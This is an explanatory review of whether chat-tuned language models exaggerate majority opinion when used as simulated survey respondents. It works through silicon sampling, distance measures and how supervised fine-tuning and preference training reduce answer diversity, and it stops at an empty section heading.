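# Whether language models reflect majority opinion, and what that does to simulated polls and juries

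## What it means for a model to reflect a majority

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because it learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, researchers and companies now use models as stand-ins for people, such as survey respondents and mock jurors. Some legal proposals would also use them as a guide to what a community finds acceptable. These uses depend on how the model's answers compare with those people would give. People are usually unevenly divided when they disagree, and a model that leaned toward the larger side would make them look more united than they are. Researchers dispute whether current models do this, partly because "reflecting the majority" can mean several things.

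### From text predictor to simulated respondent

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build an assistant in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations continue. The result is a base model, which, given the opening of a forum quarrel, will continue it in the style of the people taking part. In post-training, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts the model until the assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants, often with the help of people who pick the better of two replies. The result is a post-trained or chat-tuned model, the kind the public uses.

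To get a model to answer as a particular person, a researcher writes a persona prompt, a short description of that person placed before the question. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, told GPT-4 that it was a US voter answering a survey in 2020, gave it a sex, race, level of education and religion, and then asked the survey question almost word for word. Base models are poor at following instructions, so researchers have to put the description in a document that the model can continue. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, wrote the start of an interview transcript in which the participant mentions being a Democrat and the interviewer moves on to household finances. The model then supplied the participant's next reply. Adding up many such replies gives a simulated poll. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this emulation and distinguish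 it from estimation, in which the researcher asks the model directly what share of people would give each answer.

The practice and its usual name, silicon sampling, come from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of Americans, so they took the mix of people from a real survey, the American National Election Studies, and only the answers from the model. For each respondent they wrote a first-person backstory covering such things as race, age, party and church attendance, ended it with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for, and read off the probability of each candidate's name. In symbols:

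P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

V is the vote and B is the backstory. The survey supplies P(B), the frequency of each kind of person, and GPT-3 supplies P(V | B), the probability that a person of that kind votes a given way.

In GPT-3's simulations, the Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020. Among the survey respondents, it was 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%. The Democrat led among respondents each time, so GPT-3 exaggerated the majority in the first two elections and understated it in the third. These results don't show a consistent lean. Individual simulated votes matched the real ones in 85% to 89% of cases. To make this comparison, Argyle and colleagues assigned each simulated voter wholly to the likelier candidate. That rule causes few errors for strong partisans, where agreement was 97%, but considerably more for people whose backstory leaves the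 vote open. Among pure independents, agreement in 2020 was 53%, barely above chance.

They called this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning how accurately the patterns of attitude and background in a model mirror those in human subgroups. Later tests have had mixed results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found fidelity for some outcomes and distorted portrayals of groups for others. It also cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, a large gain that still leaves much of the variation unexplained. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of sampling from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human sample. Some of the disagreement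 between studies may come from researchers' choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four that every such study has to make: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, how much the prompt reveals about the person, and how to get answers on a scale.

### Four meanings, one question

Take a town of 1,000 adults and ask them whether to close the main square to cars. Suppose 600 say yes and 400 say no. "Yes" is then the modal answer, the one that more people give than any other. (With three or more options a modal answer can fall well short of half.)

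Suppose a chat-tuned model is asked the question without a persona and answers yes. Its default answer matches the majority, but this tells us very little about how well it would simulate the town, because a single reply has to take one side and the model wasn't asked to represent the townspeople. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates this default from steerability, which is how faithfully a model can take up a view when prompted to. One can exist without the other. A model might answer yes every time by default and still argue convincingly for no when given the persona of a shopkeeper who depends on passing traffic.

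A different claim is that the simulated town gives the modal answer more often than the real people do, which is what "majority lean" means from here on. An example would be 770 yes answers from 1,000 persona prompts written to match the 1,000 adults. In the extreme case, called modal collapse, all or nearly all 1,000 answers are yes.

Repeated identical answers are easy to mistake for a lean. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times, and 57% of the persona-question pairs produced an identical answer every time. That result alone is compatible with a perfect poll, because real people mostly repeat themselves too. If 600 personas always answered yes and 400 always answered no, they would exactly match a population split 60% to 40%. But each persona in the study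 consisted of six demographic facts. Thousands of real people fit any such description and disagree with one another, and a fixed answer assigns all of them the same opinion.

The simulation might instead come out at 430 yes and 570 no. This is a slant, a shift toward one section of opinion, in this case the losing one. A slant can also favour the winning side. If the model gives the greener answer on every subject and the town happens to be green, the result could again be 770 yes, and we couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model had a slant or a majority lean. To tell them apart, we need other questions on which the favoured section is in the minority. A model can also have both. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 converged on the modal views of liberals and moderates in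 particular, including an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden.

The last meaning concerns groups within the public. Suppose 600 of the adults live in the old town, where 450 favour closing the square and 150 oppose it, and the other 400 live on newer estates at the edge, where 150 are in favour and 250 against. If every old-town persona answers yes and every estate persona answers no, the simulated total of 600 to 400 is correct, but the simulation has lost all 150 opponents in the old town and all 150 supporters on the estates. Anyone reading the results by neighbourhood would conclude that where people live determines what they think. This report uses "flattening" to mean showing a group's members as more alike than they are. Li and colleagues call it homogenization, and define it as the underrepresentation of minority opinions within simulated subgroups.

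### Measuring a simulated public against a real one

The commonest yardstick is total variation distance. For each possible answer, take the difference between the real share H and the model's share M, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

TVD = ½ × Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

For the town with 770 simulated yes answers, this is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.77| + |0.40 − 0.23|) = 0.17, which means 17% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answer to make the poll correct. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. GPT-3's three election results were off by 0.013, 0.045 and 0.060 on this scale. Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 four-option questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and found that an even guess of 25% for each answer was, on average, 0.25 away from the general public's answers. A simulation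 that scores 0.25 on such questions is therefore no better than an even guess.

Total variation distance treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, and many survey answers come in an order. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a public that unanimously answers "A great deal". A model that always gives "A fair amount" and a model that always gives "Not at all" both score 1, though the first has nearly got it right. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far each answer has to move as well as how many have to. With four ordered answers, one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

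W = |H₁ − M₁| + |(H₁ + H₂) − (M₁ + M₂)| + |(H₁ + H₂ + H₃) − (M₁ + M₂ + M₃)|

A survey with four possible answers might split the town into 35% strongly for, 25% somewhat for, 25% somewhat against and 15% strongly against. One simulation turns all the strong supporters into mild ones, giving 0, 60, 25 and 15. Another turns them into strong opponents, giving 0, 25, 25 and 50, which reverses the result of the vote. The total variation distance is 0.35 for both, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.35 for the first and 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 for the second. Santurkar and colleagues convert the Wasserstein distance into an alignment score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its largest possible value, here 3, and subtracting the result from 1. The two simulations score 0.88 and 0.65. With only two possible answers, the Wasserstein and total variation distances are equal.

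Neither distance shows in which direction a simulation has gone wrong. For that it helps to look at the share of non-modal answers, which Li and colleagues call the variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − p_m

where p_m is the share of the most common answer in whichever set of answers one is looking at. In the real town it is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

| Town | Yes | No | TVD from the real town | Non-modal share |
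|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 600 | 400 | – | 0.40 |
| Majority lean | 770 | 230 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Modal collapse | 1,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Slant toward no | 430 | 570 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Flattened neighbourhoods | 600 | 400 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The lean and the slant are equally far from the truth and differ only in the last column. The flattened town passes on both measures when they are computed for the whole town. Its errors appear only when the figures are computed separately for each neighbourhood. The error is then 0.25 in the old town and 0.375 on the estates, and the non-modal share is zero in both.

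Counting how often a simulated person gives the same answer as the real one rewards modal collapse. If a share p_i of people hold view i and the model gives view i with probability q_i, the expected rate of matches is Σ p_i × q_i. In our town, where 60% of people say yes, a model that says yes 60% of the time matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people, while a model that always says yes matches 60%. A short proof by Li and colleagues covers any number of options. The sum is a weighted average of the p_i, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and always giving the modal answer reaches that maximum. On a 2020 survey question about abortion, always giving each subgroup's modal answer scored 0.56, while the survey's own distribution of answers scored 0.44.

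Li and colleagues suggest that language models homogenize opinion because their training maximises this kind of accuracy. That seems doubtful for pre-training, which scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. This score is highest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Their argument is more plausible for post-training, which rewards replies that people like.

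### A simple model of the majority lean

Let p be the true share of the majority answer and q its share in the simulation. A one-parameter way to describe a lean is

q = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

With b = 1, the simulation is exact. As b grows, the larger side takes a larger share. The formula amounts to raising the odds to the power b. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 3.375 to 1 with b = 3, so a 60% majority turns into 77%, as in the table above. With the same b, a 90% majority's odds go from 9 to 1 to 729 to 1, or 99.9%.

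Measured by total variation distance, the error is larger on the close question, where the 60% majority gains 17 points, than on the lopsided one, where the 90% majority gains only 10. But the lopsided question loses a larger share of its dissenters. They fall from 10% of the public to about one simulated person in 730, while the close question keeps more than half of its dissenters (23% instead of 40%). A researcher who wanted to hear from the 10% would need a very large simulated sample to find any of them.

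*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for this shape, based on the tendency of people who rate replies to prefer familiar-sounding text. It models the reward for a reply as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of the base model's probability of producing it. Preference training then maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for straying from the base model. Among replies of equal quality, the trained model's probability for each reply is the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With two possible answers, this is the formula above with b = 1 + α/β. *Verbalized Sampling* also estimates α from 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and gets 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model, so b is above 1. However, p in this derivation is the base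 model's probability, which equals the public's share only to the extent that the base model represents public opinion accurately.

A slight majority among the raters could have the same effect. Dierking and colleagues point out that standard training can amplify a small gap in reward into a strong preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the yes reply. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, training multiplies the base model's odds of replying yes by 1.5 raised to some power, and the power grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for straying from the base model. If the base model replies yes 60% of the time, its odds start at 1.5 to 1. With a power of 2, training raises them to 1.5 × 1.5² = 3.375 to 1, or 77% again.

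The same arithmetic applies to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Sampling a one-word answer at temperature T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T. Argyle and colleagues sampled text from GPT-3 at 0.7, which would turn a 60% answer into 64% even without post-training. Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the real answers of groups of people at a temperature of 0.001 (b = 1,000) to get a purely modal version of each group, then checked whether a model was closer to the real group or the modal one.

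Still, the formula is an illustration, not a measured law, and 3 is just a convenient value. No single b fits even the small models that Jang and colleagues asked to produce answers in a 70/30 ratio. The chat-tuned Llama model missed by 0.02, which puts b close to 1. The chat-tuned Mistral and Qwen models missed by 0.30, as a model would if it always gave the likelier answer, and no finite b produces that error. The formula also can't describe a model that gives the minority's answer more often than the majority's, because for any positive b the larger side stays larger.

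The result also depends on whether one sharpens the whole town at once or each neighbourhood separately. With b = 3, sharpening the whole town puts support for closing the square at 77%. Sharpening each neighbourhood separately raises support from 75% to 96% in the old town and lowers it from 37.5% to 18% on the estates. These two exaggerations partly cancel, so support across the town comes out at 65%.

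## The case that chat models give the majority's answer

People who think that chat-tuned models lean toward the majority make two claims. The first is that, when asked to answer as members of a group, these models give the group's most common answer far more often than its members do. The second is that the training that turns a base model into an assistant rewards the most common answers, so any model trained this way should lean toward the majority. Evidence for the first claim comes mainly from survey comparisons from 2023 and 2025. The second rests on a short algebraic argument and, since 2026, on experiments that track models through each stage of training.

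### An early sign

Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions a model's answers reflect when nobody has given it an identity. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, on subjects from guns to automation. Pew's records show how the US public and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65, answered each question. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

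OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its views might have resembled nobody's, or it might have settled on the most common answers of some real group. To find out, Santurkar and colleagues compared it with a version of each political group that kept only the group's most common answer to each question. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 had converged on the most common answers of liberals and moderates, which no other model did. But it matched the full spread of opinion in these groups poorly. Across the dataset, it scored 0.705 for alignment with actual moderates, while ada, a small OpenAI base model, scored 0.822. A researcher who compared only top answers would have missed this problem and called text-davinci-003 highly representative of Democrats.

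This is weak evidence for a general lean because it concerns only one of nine models, from 2022, and that model gave its sharp answers without being assigned a persona. Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the assigned group's views, but every model still represented some groups better than others.

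### 395 personas and two questions

To test personas directly, Li and colleagues sorted 6,475 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies by sex, race, education and religion. Of the 720 possible combinations, they dropped those that included a catch-all religious category or matched no respondent. Each of the remaining 395 became a persona, such as a Hispanic Roman Catholic man with a graduate degree.

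Every persona got two questions. The first was about when the law should permit abortion, with four options from "never" to "always as a matter of personal choice", plus "other". The second was about policy toward unauthorised immigrants, with four options from deportation as felons to citizenship without penalties. The models were GPT-4 and the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

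Li and colleagues measured the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. For GPT-4, they read the probability that the programming interface reports for each answer number. For Llama, they supplied every possible reply in turn ("The answer would be 3"), recorded the probability the model gave it, and rescaled the results to add up to one. This gives a persona's full distribution of answers without sampling noise, and the temperature setting does not affect it.

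They then computed how often each persona's answers would be expected to match those of the real people in its cell. They compared the results with two benchmarks, a simulator that always gives the cell's most common answer and one that reproduces the cell's real spread of answers.

| | Abortion, personas equal | Abortion, weighted | Immigration, personas equal | Immigration, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
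| Always the modal answer | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| The survey's own spread | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The models look worse than both benchmarks in the columns that count all personas equally, but this is largely an artefact of tiny cells. The average cell has 16 respondents, but three quarters of the sample is white and most of it is Christian or unaffiliated, so many cells hold far fewer. The survey's 40 Hindus, for example, are spread over as many as 60 combinations of sex, race and education. A cell with one person is unanimous by definition, so both benchmarks score a perfect 1 there.

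We can work out the size of the distortion. Draw two answers at random from a cell of n respondents, putting the first back before drawing the second. With probability 1/n we have drawn the same person twice, and the answers are bound to agree. If the true chance that two people of this kind agree is s, the cell will therefore show, on average,

s + (1 − s)/n

When s = 0.4, the value is 0.70 in a cell of two people and 0.44 in a cell of 16. Weighting the cells by the number of people in them reduces the average distortion to about (1 − s) × 395/6,475, or less than 0.04, so the weighted columns are the ones to read.

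In those columns, three of the models score higher on abortion than a simulator that matched the survey's spread of answers in every cell, and all four do so on immigration. These higher scores are the clearest sign that the models lean toward the majority's answer. A simulator with the right spread in every cell would score 0.45 on immigration. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a simulator that scores 0.55 must give more concentrated answers than people do. The average chance that two independent answers from the same persona agree must be at least 0.55²/0.45, or about two thirds, compared with 0.45 for people.

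The immigration scores could also be explained by a simulator ignoring the persona and giving everyone the most common answer. Before weighting, 54.8% of respondents chose citizenship for those who meet certain requirements, so giving that answer every time would score about 0.55. On abortion, 49.9% chose "always as a matter of personal choice", so the same method would score about 0.50, slightly more than GPT-4 scored with demographic details.

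Li and colleagues also measured the concentration directly, by counting the personas for which fewer than 5% of answers differed from the most common one. On abortion this was true of 40% of the real cells, and of 80% of the simulated ones for GPT-4 and the largest Llama. On immigration it was true of 30% of the real cells and nearly all the simulated ones, for every model except the smallest. Tiny cells also distort this comparison, but here they make the models look closer to the human data. A cell of 20 people or fewer can fall below 5% only if it is unanimous, and one-person cells always are, so the true human figures must be lower than 40% and 30%. On abortion, the two smaller Llamas did not exceed the 40% recorded for real cells: the 70-billion model was at 40% and the 8-billion model at 30%. Li and colleagues reply that 5% is an arbitrary cut-off and that the models' answers are more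 uniform over the range as a whole. They also note that the smallest model, often the least accurate, was the least uniform, as one would expect if accuracy and uniformity go together.

Li and colleagues also found that the models lacked what they call structural consistency, meaning that the answers for subgroups add up to the answers for the whole group. In a real survey, the answers of Black women, white women and so on add up to the answers of women, because they are the same answers. Li and colleagues queried each model with no persona, then with sex only, and then added race, education and religion one at a time. On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose "always as a matter of personal choice" until religion was added. The dominant answer across all the personas then became "only in case of rape, incest, or when the woman's life is in danger", which just 23% of respondents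 had chosen. For female personas, GPT-4's match rate was about 0.5 when the prompt gave only the sex, but about 0.35 when the answers of the detailed personas were added up.

A model that leans towards the majority should sometimes fail in this way. If it gives each group's most common answer, the answers for the small groups need not add up to the answer for the large one, just as a party can win most constituencies with a minority of the votes. Li and colleagues borrow Martin Heidegger's term *Das Man*, the anonymous "they" of "they say". On their account, a persona prompt retrieves what people in that group supposedly say, and what a broad group supposedly says isn't the sum of what its subgroups supposedly say. But the reversal on abortion could also have happened because the model was wrong about what religious Americans think. GPT-4 scored well below the 0.56 it would have earned by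 giving each cell's most common answer, so in many cells it concentrated on an answer that wasn't the most common one. Answers on immigration were more consistent, mainly because nearly every persona gave the same answer at every level of detail.

### Why a guesser should always back the favourite

Li and colleagues considered two explanations for the uniformity. The first is that the training text over-represents some views. This would change which answer a model learns as the most common, but it would not by itself remove the other answers. They prefer the second explanation, which they call the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis and which does not require any bias in the text.

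It rests on their proof that always giving the modal answer earns the most matches. The case of two answers shows why nothing short of certainty will do. Let a guesser say yes with probability q to match a stranger, when a share p of people like the stranger say yes. The probability of a match is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Raising q changes r at a constant rate of 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.6, each percentage point of guesses moved from no to yes raises the match rate by a fifth of a point. With p = 0.51, the gain is only a fiftieth of a point, but the best policy is still to say yes every time.

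Any score that counts matches with individuals favors a simulator that always gives the most common answer among people who fit a description. A market-research firm that buys whichever simulator agrees with more of its panel members will therefore choose that simulator over one with the right spread of answers. The same would happen if the firm used individual matches to choose between prompts or to train its own simulator. The exception is a description so informative that people who fit it hardly disagree. The most common answer is then nearly everyone's answer, so always giving it loses little of the spread. Six or seven demographic facts are rarely that informative outside party politics.

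It matters a great deal, then, whether developers train models on a score of this kind.

### What each kind of training rewards

Pre-training instead uses a logarithmic score, which is highest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. For our stranger, the average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which peaks at q = p. The table compares the two scores for a simulator of a 60/40 population (with natural logarithms, where less negative is better).

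| Probability of saying yes | Expected matches | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.520 | −0.67 |
| 0.77 | 0.554 | −0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | −1.85 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | minus infinity |

Confidence raises the first score and lowers the second, and complete confidence can lower the second without limit. Li and colleagues' argument therefore fails for next-word prediction, because nothing in a base model's training rewards exaggeration, though the model may still be wrong about public opinion.

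Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example replies. The score is again logarithmic, so in principle a mixed set of examples should produce a mixed model, but developers seldom supply one. Dierking and colleagues point out that if every example for a given kind of prompt takes the same position, the best-scoring model takes that position with certainty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward collapse. In its results, a fine-tuned model can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can bring a model that starts with either problem closer to the target.

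Preference training comes much closer to the guessing game. From the raters' choices between pairs of replies, the developer fits a reward model, which assigns every reply a number r so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce replies with a high average reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simplest case, in which 51% of raters prefer the first of two replies. An accurate reward model will give that reply a slightly higher reward, so a language model that maximises only average reward will produce it every time. This happens because the objective is linear in the probabilities of the replies, as it was for the guesser.

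In practice developers add a penalty for straying from the model they started with, which researchers call the reference model. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one, and β sets how much straying costs. This objective has an exact solution: multiply each reply's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescale. For two replies it says that

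new odds = old odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

If the reference model is evenly split and 60% of raters prefer yes, a model trained with β = 1 answers yes 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, and the model answers yes 98% of the time. For a 51% majority, the same two settings give 51% and 60%, and reaching 98% requires β = 0.01.

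Xiao and colleagues focus on the other factor, the old odds. They show that even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the trained model matches its raters only if the reference model was evenly split. If both the reference model and the raters favour yes by 60 to 40, the trained model says yes 69% of the time, because training counts the majority's preference twice. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one reply almost no probability, and the raters' preferences can barely raise that probability. For example, if the reference model says yes 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer no, the trained model with β = 1 still says yes almost 98% of the time.

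In this last example, the model ends up almost always giving the answer that most raters rejected, so preference collapse is not the same as a majority lean. Collapse produces a majority lean only when the reference model's most probable answer is also the public's favourite. It is unclear how often a reference model's probabilities are this lopsided for survey answers. Xiao and colleagues found such probabilities in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of full-length replies, and they suspect that length is responsible. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per word or word fragment, so two replies of different lengths can easily differ in probability by a factor of thousands. Length would not have this effect on one-word poll answers.

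Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it carries over the reference model's preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames maximising average reward, and lists a strong penalty among the usual remedies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps some probability on every reply the reference model could produce, and in that sense prevents collapse. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, hold that the objective as a whole reduces diversity by construction, whichever algorithm a developer uses.

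These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, since they all follow from the same formula. A strong penalty does limit the reward's effect, but it preserves whatever lean the reference model had. The proof that every reply keeps some probability is correct but of little help to a pollster. In the example with β = 0.1, 40% of raters preferred "no", but under 2% of the simulated answers are "no", so a simulated sample of 50 people would often contain no such answers.

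If the training objective is at fault, changing it should help. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best-scoring model gives each reply exactly the probability that the reward model implies. A practical version of this method brought the trained models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's than standard training did. This supports their diagnosis, though most of the gap remained. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a mix of views that the developer specifies in advance. They prove that this keeps every view's share from shrinking to zero, however weak the tie to the reference model becomes.

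### Whose majority the raters are

So far "majority" has meant the majority of raters. Even an accurate record of their preferences could point to an answer other than the majority's, for two reasons.

The first appears when there are more than two replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that when raters differ in unobserved ways, a reward model ends up ranking replies by a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others in pairwise comparisons. Suppose there are three replies to the question about the town square: close it every day, close it at weekends, or leave it open. 60% of raters prefer them in that order, while the other 40% put weekend closure first, leaving it open second and daily closure last. Daily closure beats each rival 60% of the time. Weekend closure beats daily closure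 only 40% of the time but beats leaving the square open every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the compromise first, although 60% of raters wanted daily closure, and training with a weak penalty will make the chat model give the compromise almost every time. The Borda winner and the majority's choice are always the same when there are two options, but they can easily differ on a survey question with four or five ordered answers, where the Borda count is likely to favour the middle of the scale.

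The second reason is the raters' taste for familiar-sounding text. In the theory in *Verbalized Sampling*, this taste raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With the paper's lower estimate of α, 0.57, and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a 60% answer becomes a 94% answer even if no rater preferred its content. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that it persists even when the reward is estimated perfectly, because the raters really do have this taste. However, the effect favours what the base model rates most likely, which is the most common thing to write, so it would favour a vocal minority's answer on subjects where that minority does most of the writing.

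### Where in training the spread disappears

In 2026, several groups tested models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. They found that most of the drop in the variety of a model's answers came before preference training, which suggests that preference training isn't the main cause.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through post-training. They generated 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, preference training removed another 4%, and the final reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the ordinary chat version, the same three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. Both versions ended with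 a little over a third of the original diversity. A third set of models went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code, and kept 93%.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two versions to their fine-tuning data. The reasoning version's examples came from just two other models, while the chat version's came from a broader range of sources. The chat version started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that model had lost. Losses were especially large on prompts about contested values, and on one such set the reasoning version lost 78% of its diversity. Replies can be similar in meaning and still disagree, however, and on these prompts the reasoning version continued to produce replies that contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether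 the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 prompts asking for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, a tool or a vegetable. Each model answered each prompt eight times. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. He then put the same prompts to several open models at successive stages of training and counted how often each gave the most common answer among the 105 models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, gave that answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, 58% after preference training and 57% at the end of training.

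Part of that first jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities each base model gave the leading candidates. The base models already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%, and fine-tuning did not raise this share. Fine-tuning did make the large model more confident in its existing ranking. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes the same sequence for tasks that ask a model to produce something at random. Fine-tuning selects one of the distributions the base model could already produce, and preference training then refines it.

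None of these three studies is about opinion polls. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to the argument. They picked OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ in their most common answer. They then wrote training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three base models on each set. Some models had only supervised fine-tuning. Others then had DPO, which trains on preferences between pairs of replies, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a batch of the model's own answers, or both in either order.

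On the questions that the training covered, all five routes gave the group that supplied most of the examples more than its share of the model's answers. This exaggeration was smallest with GRPO as the last step and larger with DPO as the last step or supervised fine-tuning alone. The pattern persisted when Liu and colleagues recomputed the scores from the full distribution of answers, so it doesn't arise only from recording each model's likeliest answer, which would make a perfect 70/30 split look unanimous. In theory, the model with the best possible logarithmic score reproduces the mix in the data, but models given a finite amount of training on a few hundred questions are evidently some way from that.

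The models shifted in the same direction, but by less, on questions the training had not covered. The shift levelled off once one side supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a lean after training had produced it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples worked from any starting point. DPO on balanced examples had almost no effect, and removing a strong lean required a clear majority of opposing examples. The formula for preference training predicts this, because evenly divided raters have odds of 1, and multiplying the model's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. To bring a model from 99% back to 50% with β = 0.1, about 61% of the comparisons would have to favour the other side. So the stage at which a lean first appears may matter less than the fact that later stages can't remove it. Smaller models also picked up the lean when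 they learned from ordinary task data generated by the trained models, even though the data contained no opinion questions.

This evidence concerns a model's default answers, but simulated polls use personas. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards a one-sided default makes it harder to steer. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas in which the two options express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and always rewarded the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, and when they failed, they gave the trained side's answer regardless of the prompt. Weakening the penalty for straying from the original model made this worse under both forms of preference training. The models'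 ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but eventually declined too. The experiment shows that training a model's default answers can also affect its personas. It doesn't show how much this happens in the models people use, because commercial training is never this one-sided, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge.

Evidence is mixed on how reasoning before answering affects a model's tendency to give the majority's answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning brought the models' answers back close to the proportions in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of models trained to use it and found the final answers no more diverse. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

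Parikh's census also shows most clearly that models can concentrate on one answer more than people do without choosing the answer most common among people. For 20 of his categories, psychologists had recorded the first example that came to mind for American students around 2004. On average, the models' favourite made up 69% of their answers, compared with 36% for the students' favourite. But when Parikh gave each model one vote, the models' favourite matched the students' in only five of the 14 categories with complete human data.

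## The case that the lean is not toward the majority

Critics of the majority account think that simulated opinions, like the one-word answers in Parikh's census, often concentrate on something other than the most common human answer. They disagree about what that is. Some find a slant toward the views of liberal, educated or Western respondents, or toward answers that sound acceptable. Others find errors whose direction varies by topic. Still others attribute much of the apparent lean to the order and labels of the answers in the prompt.

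### Toward liberals, graduates and the West

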